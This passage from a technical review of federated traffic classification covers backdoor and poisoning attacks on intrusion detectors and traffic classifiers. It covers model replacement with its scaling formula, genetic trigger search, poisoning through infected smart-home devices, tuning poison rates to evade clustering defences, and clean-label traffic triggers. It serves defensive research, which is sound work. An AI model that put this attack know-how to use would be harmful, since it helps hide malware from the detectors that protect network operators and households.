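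They also tested differential privacy, which formally limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record, in this case a flow. Each client caps the influence of individual flows during training and adds random noise. F1 fell mainly for rare classes. In the home with less traffic, F1 for web traffic barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.5%, while system traffic fell from 66.6% to 33.2% and social networks from 24.7% to 0.7%. Each round also took about 3.4 times as long. They tried only one setting and did not tune it, so a better one might do less harm. Still, protecting traffic this way may remove much of the wider coverage that clients joined for.

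### Whether less data moves

Bakopoulou and colleagues expected federated learning to reduce communication if training converged quickly. Whether it reduces communication depends on the size of the model and the number of rounds. The table gives rough estimates for three studies, based on their published designs. It assumes four bytes per parameter or feature, and one byte for each byte of traffic that FedETC takes as input.

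| Study | Parameters | One upload of the model | One client's training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar, small model, larger home | 646 | 2.6 KB | 51 MB |
| Jozsa and colleagues | 2.3 million | 9 MB | 7 MB in a full buffer |
| Jin and colleagues | 162 million | 650 MB | 0.65 MB |

In the two-home study, all 20 uploads from the larger home total about a thousandth of the size of the data they replace. In FedETC, a single upload is about a thousand times larger than the client's data. In the experiment by Jozsa and colleagues, an upload is similar in size to the client's data, but training ran for 112 rounds, whereas a client would send each flow to a central server only once. Saving bandwidth is therefore a good reason to federate when the model is small and clients have a lot of traffic, but not when the model is large and they have little.

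Clients can train for longer between uploads, but this does not reliably reduce the total number of uploads. Mun and Lee gave each client an equal random share of the data and needed over ten times fewer rounds to reach 95% accuracy with 30 local epochs than with one. But when Bakopoulou and colleagues used data from real Chrome users, going from one local epoch to ten raised the average number of rounds needed to reach an F1 score of 84% from 7 to 756. They think their simple model overfitted to each user's data.

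HFL-FlowLLM reduces uploads by sending only the additional matrices, but each client must first download the shortened language model. Tian and Yuan report training costs about 87% lower than those of other federated methods for language models. Their simulated clients had 12 to 48 GB of graphics memory, far more than a typical home gateway has.

### Standards and deployment

Mobile network standards already provide for federated learning. TS 23.288, a specification by 3GPP, the body that develops these standards, has a clause titled *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*. An NWDAF is a 5G network component that analyses data about the network and makes predictions. One NWDAF acts as the server and others, in different areas, act as clients. They share models and training results but not the input data. ETSI (2024), the European standards body, published a version of TS 23.288 in May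 2024. A later 3GPP draft specifies how an NWDAF registers as a server or client so that others can find it.

The procedure covers network analytics in general, and its inclusion in a standard does not show that operators use it. For traffic classification, the evidence consists of standards and simulations. Jozsa and colleagues used traffic from real organisations, and Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar used traffic from real homes, but both groups simulated the federation. *Impact of Server-Side Aggregation on Federated Traffic Classification Under Heterogeneous Data Distributions* (June 2026) still described deployment in realistic environments as challenging. A live federation would also have to deal with clients that lose their connection, run different software versions or label the same traffic differently.

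## Simulated attacks by malicious clients

In most attack experiments, researchers simulate a federation and let the attacker run some of the clients. A malicious client receives the global model like the others, but it can train on false data and return any parameters. An attacker who runs a client therefore has far more power than one who controls only a device behind an honest client.

### Goals, knowledge and powers

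A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) adds a third aim to the usual two for a backdoor attack: the backdoor should keep working for several rounds after the attack.

An attacker who wants a port scan or file theft to pass as web browsing also sends that traffic, so they could add the trigger to it if real packets can carry the trigger. Attackers of image classifiers often lack this control. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a car that recognises road signs, where the attacker cannot alter the pictures the car's camera takes.

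"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" also argues against backdoors that need a special pattern in the input. The attacker has to poison the training and then alter the input, whereas an evasion attack only requires altering the input. The paper therefore favors semantic backdoors, which respond to a feature that inputs can already have, such as green paint on a car. The objection applies to traffic triggers too, since a malicious client gets a copy of the global model and could use it to search for changes that evade detection. A backdoor might still be more useful than evasion if one trigger works on many flows and survives further training, but an experiment would have to compare the two.

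Nazzal and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model the server sends out and can record the feature values of legitimate traffic by listening on the network. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, point out that on wireless networks a malicious client could also overhear the parameters that honest clients transmit and build a model that resembles theirs.

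Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker controls a client's training data, its training procedure and the parameters it returns, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server combines models or what honest clients do. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) grades attackers by the powers they use. A weak attacker alters only the data, a median one also alters the training or scales the result, and a strong one exploits global information from the server. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) also allows malicious clients to coordinate. None of these attackers needs clean-label poisoning, because a client supplies its own labels.

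An attacker can add fake clients or compromise real ones, according to *CARVY-FL* (2026). Wan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning had been widely reported, so the evidence on such attacks comes from simulations.

### Replacing the global model

A malicious client can try to plant a backdoor simply by training on triggered inputs with false labels and returning the resulting model. This often fails because the server averages that model with models from honest clients.

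Suppose ten clients have equal weight. The global value of one parameter is 0.30, and the attacker's backdoored model needs it to be 0.50. If the nine honest clients return 0.30 and the attacker returns 0.50, the server computes

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.32,

which is only a tenth of the change the attacker wanted. If the attacker multiplies the change of 0.20 by ten, and so returns 2.30, the server computes

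0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.50.

When the attacker does this for every parameter, the new global model is the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. For a client whose share of the weight is p, the value to return is

L = G + (X − G) ÷ p,

where G is the current global value and X the value in the backdoored model.

The formula assumes that the honest clients' changes cancel out. If the honest clients had returned 0.33 on average, the result would have been 0.527 instead of 0.50. Early in training, honest clients tend to move the model a lot and in similar directions, so the error can be large. Their changes increasingly cancel as the model converges, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack works better near convergence. A smaller multiplier replaces the model only partly, but in their tests the attack could still work well.

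The multiplier the attacker needs also depends on how the server applies the average. In the image experiment, ten of 100 clients trained in each round, and the server moved the global model by only a tenth of their average change. The attacker therefore had to multiply its change by 100. Multiplying by ten would have been enough if the server had applied the full average.

The images came from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. The researchers tried three features as backdoors: green paint, racing stripes and a vertically striped wall in the background. They let one malicious client take part in one round, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calls a single-shot attack. The global model immediately labelled almost 100% of the attacked test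 images as birds, without losing accuracy on the main task. These 1,000 test images were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the results give little evidence of how far the backdoor generalised.

Data poisoning without the multiplication failed completely in the single-shot test. It could work if the attacker took part often, but it needed many more clients. An attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. In a second task, predicting the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, model replacement needed eight malicious users to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, while data poisoning needed at least 400.

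The researchers followed the single-shot backdoors for 95 more rounds, in which only honest clients trained. The backdoors' success gradually declined. It declined more slowly for the striped wall than for green cars, probably because the honest clients had more pictures that resembled green cars and their training overwrote the backdoor. Similarly, a traffic trigger made from feature values that are common in honest flows may fade sooner than one made from rare values, though rare values would be easier to notice.

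A weakness of model replacement is that 2.30 stands out among values near 0.30. *Coward* (2025) describes such updates as easy to detect and lists several later attacks. Some limit the size of the malicious change, some hide the backdoor in parameters tied to inactive neurons, and one splits the trigger among several clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They argued that a server using secure aggregation cannot see individual updates, and that honest clients with non-IID data also return unusual ones. They also trained some malicious models with a penalty for looking anomalous. Researchers still use model replacement to test defences, and the primary threat in *CARVY-FL* is a backdoor combined with model replacement.

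### GABAttack's search for a trigger

Nazzal and colleagues' GABAttack was the first published backdoor attack aimed at federated traffic classification in general. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT* (2020) had earlier backdoored a federated anomaly detector for smart devices, but it did so through devices behind honest clients. Unlike model replacement, the published GABAttack procedure does not multiply the malicious client's changes. It focuses on choosing a trigger that suits the data and the model.

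A trigger is a set of positions in the feature vector and a value to write at each one. With 216 features, there are more than 1.6 million ways to choose just three positions, even before choosing values, so trying every combination is impractical. Nazzal and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with arbitrary triggers and makes new ones by combining parts of two triggers (crossover) or changing one at random (mutation). It then keeps mostly the best triggers, along with a few poor ones so that the search does not settle too early on one kind, and repeats.

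"Best" means the highest fitness, which they define as

f = attack success rate − γ × accuracy drop,

where γ sets how heavily a loss of ordinary accuracy counts. Suppose trigger A succeeds on 99% of attacked flows and costs three percentage points of accuracy, while trigger B succeeds on 96% and costs one point. With γ = 1, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.95, so A wins. With γ = 2, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.94, so B wins. Nazzal and colleagues do not report the γ they used, nor which class was the target.

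The attacker's training objective has a separate term for stealth. It adds to the usual classification loss

ρ × ‖Δₘ − Δ̄‖,

where Δₘ is the malicious client's change to the model, Δ̄ is the average change by honest clients, and ρ is a weight. The double bars denote the distance between the two. The attacker cannot see the honest changes and so estimates their average from the shared global model. The researchers acknowledge that this term does not guarantee a malicious update close to the honest ones.

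They tested GABAttack on the Moore dataset, a long-used collection of flows described by statistics. Its classes include web traffic, mail, databases, two kinds of file-transfer traffic and attacks. All three of their classifiers use long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which are neural network layers designed for sequences. The simplest has one LSTM layer, the second adds a convolutional layer before it, and the third has two LSTM layers. LSTMs are a slightly odd choice for flow statistics, because the order of the statistics in the vector has no meaning. The researchers also tried decision trees and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, but left out the results because these models did poorly on the main task.

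In the centralised test, the poisoned flows went straight into the training data. The models classified between 93.16% and 95.75% of ordinary flows correctly, and the attack success rate was 99% for the simplest model and 100% for the other two. This is good evidence that such networks can learn a feature-space trigger alongside their normal task.

In the federated test, ten clients trained in each round on IID data, and the attack began in the fourth round. Each malicious client searched for its own trigger, added it to at most half of its training data, and then trained for three epochs, as the honest clients did. The attack success rate averaged about 99.98% in the attack round, then 98.73% and 98.20% in the next two rounds. The researchers report that the global model stayed accurate on ordinary flows, although the most complex network was less accurate in the first few rounds.

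### Interpreting the 99.98%

These federated results are surprisingly strong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning without multiplication could not plant a backdoor in one round, yet GABAttack apparently did so almost perfectly.

A large share of malicious clients could explain part of this, but the share is unclear because the text gives 10%, the caption of the attack success graph gives 20%, and the caption of the model accuracy graph gives 50%. In a round with ten clients, one, two or five could be malicious. If all clients have equal amounts of data and each malicious client poisons half of its own, 5%, 10% or 25% of that round's training data is poisoned. An attacker with five of the ten clients would also have half the weight in the average, which few operators would expect to survive. If the captions are right, the two graphs also come from different experiments, so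 the high attack success and the preserved accuracy may not describe the same model.

The search itself may explain more of the attack's success, because a genetic algorithm that rewards triggers for producing the target label could find changes that fool even an honestly trained model. That would be evasion, which doesn't require poisoned clients. Nazzal and colleagues do not report how often their triggers work on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the 99.98% came from the backdoor. The same is true of the 98.20% two rounds later, since an evasive trigger could also keep working. Even if the backdoor did cause that result, two rounds is a short follow-up compared with the 95 in the image experiment.

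The researchers' measure of success is reasonable but generous. Each malicious client had its own trigger, so they tested each trigger separately on the global model in the attack round. This fits an attacker who needs only one working trigger, but it does not show whether one pattern would work for every attacker in a group. The researchers leave coordinated attacks to future work.

The IID data probably made the attack easier, because a trigger fitted to one client's flows also suits the other clients' flows when they all have the same mix of traffic. In the earlier example of a student residence and an accounting firm, an attacker at the firm would have no Discord flows to test a trigger on. But when honest clients are very similar, an unusual malicious update is also easier to spot, so a server that compares updates might have caught the attack. Nazzal and colleagues tested no detector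 and no robust aggregation, and their claim that the attack is evasive rests on the small loss of accuracy.

The Moore flows also limit the study because they date from the early 2000s, long before QUIC and TLS 1.3, and their WWW class combines services that a modern operator wants to tell apart. The triggers are defined as changes to feature values, which real packets may be unable to produce. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that networks trained on these statistics can learn artificial triggers, and that averaging over ten similar clients did not visibly stop the triggers from working. It does not establish that a member of a real federation could get hostile traffic past the classifier.

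### Later attacks on intrusion detectors

More recent studies mostly attack federated intrusion detectors, and many of them test simpler forms of poisoning than a backdoor. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, poisoned one of ten clients in a federation that used FedAvg. They used two public families of intrusion data, known as CIC and UNSW, and a neural network with two outputs, benign and malicious. The attacker had full knowledge of the data and the model. The researchers compared three attacks:

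- label flipping, which changed the labels of randomly chosen benign flows
- feature poisoning, which altered the features that mattered most to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees
- VagueGAN, which added artificial flows produced by a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other

Label flipping poisoned between 1% and 25% of the client's data. Neither it nor VagueGAN had a significant effect on the global model's accuracy, whereas feature poisoning succeeded while accuracy stayed high. The paper says that the server can easily detect the two attacks that failed. Dilution is a simpler explanation for the failure of label flipping. The client had a tenth of the training flows, so even when 25% of its data was poisoned, only 2.5% of all flows in the federation had false labels. Plain FedAvg also does not check for poisoning.

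The successful attack is also hard to compare with GABAttack. Its stated goal was to make the global model less reliable and precise, which is closer to untargeted poisoning than to planting a backdoor. To calculate the success rate of label flipping, the researchers flipped every label in the test set and measured accuracy against the false labels. This measure involves no trigger, and with two classes it equals the model's error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time would therefore have an "attack success rate" of 5% even with no attacker.

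The data may also be incomplete. Both datasets have exactly 1,048,575 examples, the number of rows that fit under a header in an Excel sheet. If a spreadsheet program cut the files off, any attack types that appear only after that point would be missing.

A single configuration is a poor guide to the effects of label flipping. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) studied these attacks systematically in federated intrusion detection in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*. They found effects that ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset, and mitigation was harder when the clients' data differed. Nowroozi and colleagues divided one dataset into ten segments, so their negative result may not carry over to organisations with different traffic.

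The effect of an attack also depends on how the server combines models. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients flipped labels in CICIDS2017, a public intrusion dataset, and each client's data contained different subtypes of attack. The server gathered the clients' decision trees into one large forest instead of averaging parameters. The forest's accuracy was 0.9996 without an attack and remained stable at all four poisoning rates, even with no defence. The malicious client's own model became steadily less accurate as the share of false labels rose. The study proposes this drop in accuracy as a warning sign that the server can measure without seeing anyone's data. It would be much less useful against a backdoor, because a well-made backdoored model remains accurate on ordinary flows.

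*When Does Trust Help?* (October 2026) returns to actual backdoors in federated intrusion detection, mainly to test defences. It varies how strong the attack is, how much the clients' data differ and what share of the clients are malicious.

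## Poisoning through devices behind honest clients

A home gateway can follow every rule of its federation and still train on malicious traffic, because it learns from whatever the devices behind it send. An attacker who controls one of those devices, such as a hacked camera, therefore supplies training data without joining the federation. Unlike a malicious client, the attacker cannot control the training or the parameters that the gateway returns. Image experiments seldom model this kind of attack, since each client usually starts with a fixed set of pictures.

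Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, tested whether this is enough to plant a backdoor in DÏoT, a federated intrusion detector for smart-home devices.

### How DÏoT learns what is normal

DÏoT (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) has no examples of attacks to learn from, so it learns how each type of device normally communicates and raises an alarm when a device departs from that. The home gateways are the clients, and they train a separate global model for each device type. Smart-home devices have few functions, so a model of one type can be quite strict. In the researchers' tests, a single model for all devices raised around eight false alarms a day, while the separate models raised none.

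The gateway first turns each packet into a symbol. The symbol depends on seven properties: the packet's direction, the type of port at each end, its length, its TCP flags, its protocols and the gap since the previous packet. Packets that agree on all seven get the same symbol. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then reads the previous 20 symbols and estimates the probability of the next one. A packet is anomalous if the network gave it a probability below 0.01. The gateway raises an alarm when

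(anomalous packets in a window) ÷ (all packets in the window) > 0.5,

with 250 packets in a window.

The researchers tested DÏoT by infecting five laboratory devices with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. DÏoT detected 95.6% of the attack windows and raised no false alarms in a week of traffic from 14 devices in real homes. It did worst when the malware was only waiting for commands, detecting a third of those windows.

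The design assumes that nobody has compromised the gateways and that new devices stay clean long enough for the model to learn their normal behaviour. The DÏoT paper acknowledges that an attacker could poison later retraining.

### Teaching the detector to accept malware

The attack works because DÏoT trains on traffic it has not flagged. If a compromised device mixes a little malware traffic into its normal traffic, too few packets in a window look anomalous to raise an alarm. The gateway then trains on the whole mixture as normal behaviour, and over several rounds the global model learns to classify the malware's packet sequences as benign. The attack is very similar to clean-label poisoning, because the gateway itself treats the traffic as normal and the attacker does not have to falsify any labels.

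Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues describe its strength with two rates:

poisoned data rate = (malicious traffic injected) ÷ (benign traffic of that device type at the gateway)

poisoned model rate = (gateways with a compromised device) ÷ (all gateways)

The poisoned data rate is the ratio of malicious to benign packets, so a rate of 35% means 35 malicious packets for every 100 benign ones, or about 26% of all packets. A later paper, *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023), instead divides the amount of poisoned data by the size of the client's whole dataset after poisoning, which gives a lower percentage for the same attack.

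The benign traffic came from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The malicious traffic was the Mirai data from the DÏoT study, which covers 13 types of attack behaviour, including infection, scanning and several kinds of flood. The researchers sorted the benign traffic into 24 device types and divided each type's traffic among simulated gateways. Each gateway had about 3,000 packets, or roughly two hours of traffic according to their slides.

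They first measured how much malicious traffic could pass the gateway's detector. Using 7,688 windows from five device types, they added Mirai traffic until the detector raised an alarm, which happened at an average poisoned data rate of 36.7%, with a spread of 6.5 points. At that rate only about 27% of the packets are malicious, although DÏoT's published rule requires over half to be anomalous for an alarm. This is probably because a malicious packet also makes the benign packets after it look improbable, since the network was not trained on them in that context.

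The main experiment used the traffic of a Netatmo weather station and 100 gateways. With a compromised device at 20 of the gateways and a poisoned data rate of 35%, the global model classified all of the malicious test samples as normal, an attack success rate of 100%. It still classified all of the benign samples as normal. The attack did not fully succeed when only 5% of the gateways were affected.

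If each gateway had exactly 3,000 benign packets, the 20 affected ones would have received 1,050 malicious packets each, or 21,000 in total, which is 6.5% of all the training data. The injected packets also raise the affected gateways' combined weight under FedAvg from 20% to about 25%, because these gateways accurately report larger datasets.

DÏoT's 80 clean gateways did not prevent this because they have no Mirai traffic, and so no examples showing that its sequences are malicious. They dilute what the model has learned about Mirai but do not directly contradict it. In a supervised federation, honest clients with correctly labelled port scans would push the model back towards the right answer.

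### Trading strength for stealth

The 35% result is for a server with no defence. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues then tested a server that compares the clients' models before averaging them. It used k-means, a standard method for sorting items into a chosen number of groups, to divide the models into two groups by the distances between their parameters, and discarded the smaller group as malicious. Of the 100 models, 25 came from gateways with a compromised device.

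At a poisoned data rate of 20%, the attack success rate still reached 100% after three rounds, but at 30% the clustering removed the poisoned models and the attack failed. All the gateways start each round from the same global model, so their models differ only because of the data they train on. Training on more malware traffic moves a gateway's model further from the honest ones, because its parameters have to change more to predict the malware's packets. With less malware traffic, the poisoned models were about as close to a group of honest models as honest models were to one another, so k-means could not separate them.

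The table shows how the limits fit together.

| Poisoned data rate | Malicious share of the traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | full success despite clustering, with 25% of gateways affected |
| 30% | 23% | clustering removes the poisoned models |
| 35% | 26% | full success without a server defence, with 20% of gateways affected |
| 36.7% on average | 27% | the gateway's own detector raises an alarm |

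An attacker can compensate for a lower data rate by compromising devices in more homes. According to the researchers' slides, an attack through fewer gateways needs a higher data rate, which is also easier for the server to detect. The headline attack, with 20% of gateways and a 35% data rate, would therefore probably fail against even this simple clustering. It might also fail at some gateways, because 35% is within the range where the local detector raises alarms.

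In the second defence, clipping and noise, the server scales down any client's change that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the averaged parameters. The researchers based the size limit on the honest clients' changes. Lightly poisoned changes are of similar size, so they pass almost untouched. With the strongest noise they tried, the attack success rate still reached 100% after four rounds at poisoned data rates of 20% or more, while main-task accuracy fell to 94.2%.

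Main-task accuracy here is the share of benign samples that the detector accepts, so the remaining 5.8% are false alarms. In the DÏoT study, a false alarm rate of 0.67% meant around eight alarms a day. If both studies count errors per window, a rate of 5.8% would mean about 70 alarms a day, which few households would tolerate.

The researchers' conclusion that the attack bypasses existing defences is somewhat stronger than their evidence. They used k-means to represent a family of published methods instead of testing each one, and they tested clustering separately from clipping and noise. *FLAME* (2021), which reuses these data, combines clustering, clipping and noise.

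### Real malware, simulated homes

Real infected devices sent the malicious packets in this experiment, so we know that such packets can be produced, which is a major advantage over attacks with feature-space triggers. The experiment also has a good baseline, because DÏoT detected most Mirai traffic before its model was poisoned. Evasion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 100% success rate, although it could explain much of GABAttack's.

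However, the researchers mixed the malicious and benign traffic after recording it. The weather station was not one of the five devices that Mirai infected, so its poisoned traffic combines its own packets with malware packets from other devices. A real infection might also change the order and timing of the device's normal packets, both of which DÏoT uses. The simulated homes were also unusually similar. The 46 devices fell into 24 types, so the 100 gateways shared recordings of about two devices per type on average. Real homes would differ more, which might make poisoned models harder to single out.

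The attacker would also have to infect the devices without DÏoT detecting it. In the original tests, DÏoT detected every window in which Mirai was preparing a device for infection, typically before the infection began. The threat model lets the attacker connect their own devices, but doing so in 20 homes out of 100 would take a lot of work. The attacker might have more success with devices infected before the gateway began monitoring them.

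An infected device could do little harm during the poisoning. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, a gateway with 3,000 benign packets would receive only 600 malicious ones. Mirai's floods averaged 1,413 packets per second in the DÏoT tests, so 600 packets is less than half a second of flooding. The attacker would have to delay the real attacks until the global model had learned to accept them.

A fifth of the homes training a DÏoT model could have infected devices even though only 4% of the world's home internet connections are compromised, by Nokia's estimate in *Critical networks face stealthy intrusions* (2025). Each model covers one device type, and malware often exploits a flaw in particular products. If one camera has an easily guessed password, attackers could infect a large share of the homes that own it while the overall rate stays low. Mirai dates from 2016, but botnets descended from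 it can still launch very large floods, according to Nokia's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025*.

### A backdoor without a separate trigger

The model has learned to accept the pattern of the malware's own traffic, which is the input the attacker wants misclassified, so the attacker here adds no trigger to that traffic.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues call this a backdoor, and it fits the general definition. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' semantic backdoors, such as the one triggered by green cars, also need no added trigger. *PenTiDef* (2026), a study of defences for federated intrusion detectors, simulates an attacker who changes a sample's label if the average of its values exceeds a threshold, so the trigger is again a property the sample already has.

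The difference affects how well the backdoor is hidden. As with label flipping, an operator who tests the poisoned model on the affected traffic, here Mirai's, will immediately see it fail. The backdoor stays hidden only if the operator tests on benign traffic alone or doesn't yet know the malware. The second case is quite plausible, since anomaly detection is meant to catch unknown attacks.

Main-task accuracy overstates how well the poisoned model works, because it counts only benign traffic and catching malware is a large part of an intrusion detector's job. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% on both main-task accuracy and attack success. To show that the damage is specific, an experiment would have to poison the model with one kind of malware and check that it still detects others. The study's measures do not include this check, so its results could reflect either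 a narrow backdoor or a detector that has become more permissive in general.

### Filtering at the gateway or at the server

An honest gateway can help defend the federation because it has access to the traffic and isn't controlled by the attacker. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues suggest that gateways could remove outliers from their training data, use training methods that tolerate bad data, or detect smaller injections of malicious traffic. They leave all three to future work. The earlier DÏoT paper also mentioned local filtering, and pointed out that it becomes useless if the attacker controls the gateway.

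DÏoT's detector already filters the training data locally, but it uses the model that the attacker is poisoning. Each round in which some malware traffic gets through could therefore make the next round's filter more lenient. A gateway could filter with an old, clean copy of the model, but that copy would reject legitimate changes after a software update. When many gateways report the same change at once, DÏoT treats it as an update, cancels the alarm and retrains. A widespread infection can look the same, so its designers suggest that a human expert confirm the decision.

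No one appears to have published an independent replication of the device attack, and the closest later work filters at the server. In *WeiDetect* (2025), the clients are security gateways, and a trusted server deals with malicious ones. In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), Kamiguchi and Nishio study honest gateways whose training data contain traffic from infected devices. Their system, FLANDRE, measures how far each client's model is from the previous global model, sorts the clients into two groups by this distance, and leaves out the more distant group.

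The experiments used 100 simulated clients and three public intrusion datasets. In the main test, 20% of the clients were compromised, and half of each compromised client's samples were malicious. The detector learns to place normal flows close together and flags any flow that lands far from them. The table gives the detector's F1 scores.

| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
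| Centralised, clean data | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Centralised, contaminated data | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Federated, contaminated data | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| FLANDRE, contaminated data | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

FLANDRE recovered most of the lost performance on all three datasets. Federated averaging alone helped slightly on two and hurt on the third, so dilution by clean clients is not a dependable defence. These scores come from the best round of training, and an operator without labelled test data could not tell which round that was.

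The contamination was equivalent to a poisoned data rate of 100%, yet the undefended federated detector still scored 0.948 on ToN_IoT, whereas DÏoT failed completely at 35%. This may be partly due to the type of detector and partly to the difference between a mixture of many attacks and the traffic of a single malware family. Some federated anomaly detectors may therefore be less vulnerable than DÏoT.

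Kamiguchi and Nishio also did not test FLANDRE against an attacker who was trying to hide. They varied the malicious share of a compromised client's data from 20% to 80%. The lowest share is equivalent to a poisoned data rate of 25%, which is above the 20% at which poisoned models evaded clustering in the DÏoT experiment. The researchers used clients with similar benign traffic and left non-IID traffic to future work. A home with unusual but harmless devices could also produce a model far from the others, and FLANDRE might exclude it.

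There is less evidence on filtering the data itself. Kamiguchi and Nishio compared FLANDRE with LOE-S, a method that treats suspected outliers differently from normal samples during training. They ran LOE-S on the pooled, contaminated data, where it scored 0.916, 0.742 and 0.586 on the three datasets, slightly worse each time than ordinary centralised training. Filtering at a gateway would be even harder, because only that gateway's traffic is available. Malware that makes up 6.5% of the federation's data could be a quarter of the data at an affected gateway, where it would look much less like an outlier.

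## Tests of triggers on centrally trained classifiers

In the DÏoT attack, the malware's ordinary packets served as the trigger, so the attacker did not have to alter them. An attacker who adds a trigger to other traffic must keep that traffic working, so that a port scan still finds open ports and malware still reaches its operator. Researchers have mainly studied whether this is possible using classifiers that one party trains on pooled data. These experiments leave out the effects of averaging, but they examine how to build a trigger from real packets, a problem GABAttack avoids by using feature-space triggers.

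### What a sender can change

Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes. A feature-space attack can change the byte count to 8,000 and leave the packet count and mean as they were, but no real flow could have that combination. A sender who pads the existing packets to reach 8,000 bytes raises the mean to 800. Adding ten 200-byte packets instead gives 20 packets and a mean of 400. Either way, changing one feature also changes others, which may also affect the model's output.

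A sender can also change some features in only one direction. It can add packets, pad them or wait longer between them, but it cannot make the network deliver them faster or leave out packets that the protocol requires, such as those that open a TCP connection. Those required packets are small, so padding the rest of the flow will not raise its minimum packet size.

The other endpoint controls the packets that come back, and so determines about half of the features in many feature sets. This limits the attacker less when malware contacts its operator's server, because the attacker then controls both ends. When the malware attacks someone else's server, the attacker can influence the replies only indirectly.

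Badly made packet additions are easy to notice. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) first tried copying existing packets into a recording. Wireshark, a widely used packet inspection program, then warned of reused ports and of acknowledgements for data missing from the recording.

Well-made triggers can survive in working traffic. Some of the best evidence comes from *TrapFlow* (2024), a defence that protects Tor users from observers who train classifiers to recognise websites from the timing and direction of traffic. It adds small, meaningless patterns to some of the user's traffic, so that a classifier trained on that traffic learns a backdoor. The paper includes a prototype built on the real Tor network, where pages still had to load.

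### Poisoning without false labels

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies clean-label poisoning of traffic classifiers. The attacker puts the trigger in benign traffic, which the victim correctly labels benign, and later adds the same trigger to malicious traffic.

A backdoor is harder to implant when the poisoned samples keep their correct labels, because the model can usually classify them from their other features and ignore the trigger. When a port scan is falsely labelled benign, the model has to use the trigger to fit that label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, note that this is why methods designed for false labels fail when the labels are correct.

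Severi, Boboila and colleagues therefore place the trigger in features that already strongly influence the model. They compare three ways to find these features. SHAP, a method inspired by game theory, queries the model and estimates how much each feature contributes to its predictions. The other two, entropy and the Gini index, measure how well a feature separates the classes in a decision tree. The attacker can train that tree on their own data, without access to the victim's model.

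The researchers then turn the chosen feature values back into traffic. Zeek, a network monitoring tool, converts packets into a log of connections, and the victim summarises each 30-second window of the log, separately for each internal address and destination port. Each summary gives the classifier 1,152 features, mostly counts, sums, minimums and maximums. The researchers look for a run of consecutive connections that gives the influential features the chosen values, and insert the whole run into benign traffic. They only add connections, and they keep the fields within each connection consistent with one another.

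A run of connections copied into many windows may attract attention, so the researchers also designed less conspicuous triggers. One is shorter. For another, they used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the fields in a log depend on one another, to generate new connections that resemble the surrounding traffic.

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) reran the attack while testing a defence. Their data came from CTU-13, a public set of botnet recordings, and the task was to detect a botnet called Neris. The model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The table gives average attack success rates without a defence.

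| Share of training data poisoned | Full trigger | Generated trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 29.75% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 42.05% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 51.65% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 51.25% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 62.05% |

Poisoning 0.1% of the examples was enough for the full trigger to hide half of the botnet traffic, and poisoning more than 0.5% brought little further benefit. The generated trigger makes the poisoned traffic look ordinary, but it was 18 to 44 percentage points less effective at every poisoning rate.

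These rates are more informative than GABAttack's because they include only malicious examples that a clean model would have detected. This excludes baseline errors, but not necessarily evasion. When a neural network replaced gradient boosting, the generated trigger often caused misclassification even in an unpoisoned model. The researchers regard this as an evasion attack and did not test the defence on the combination of neural network and generated trigger.

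The amount of poison an attacker needs also varies with the task. The original study covers application classification as well as malicious traffic. The 2024 experiments include a similar clean-label attack on a classifier of Windows program files, which succeeded only 34% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and needed 4% to reach 99%. The results at 0.1% on Neris are therefore a poor guide to other classifiers.

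### A different trigger for each flow

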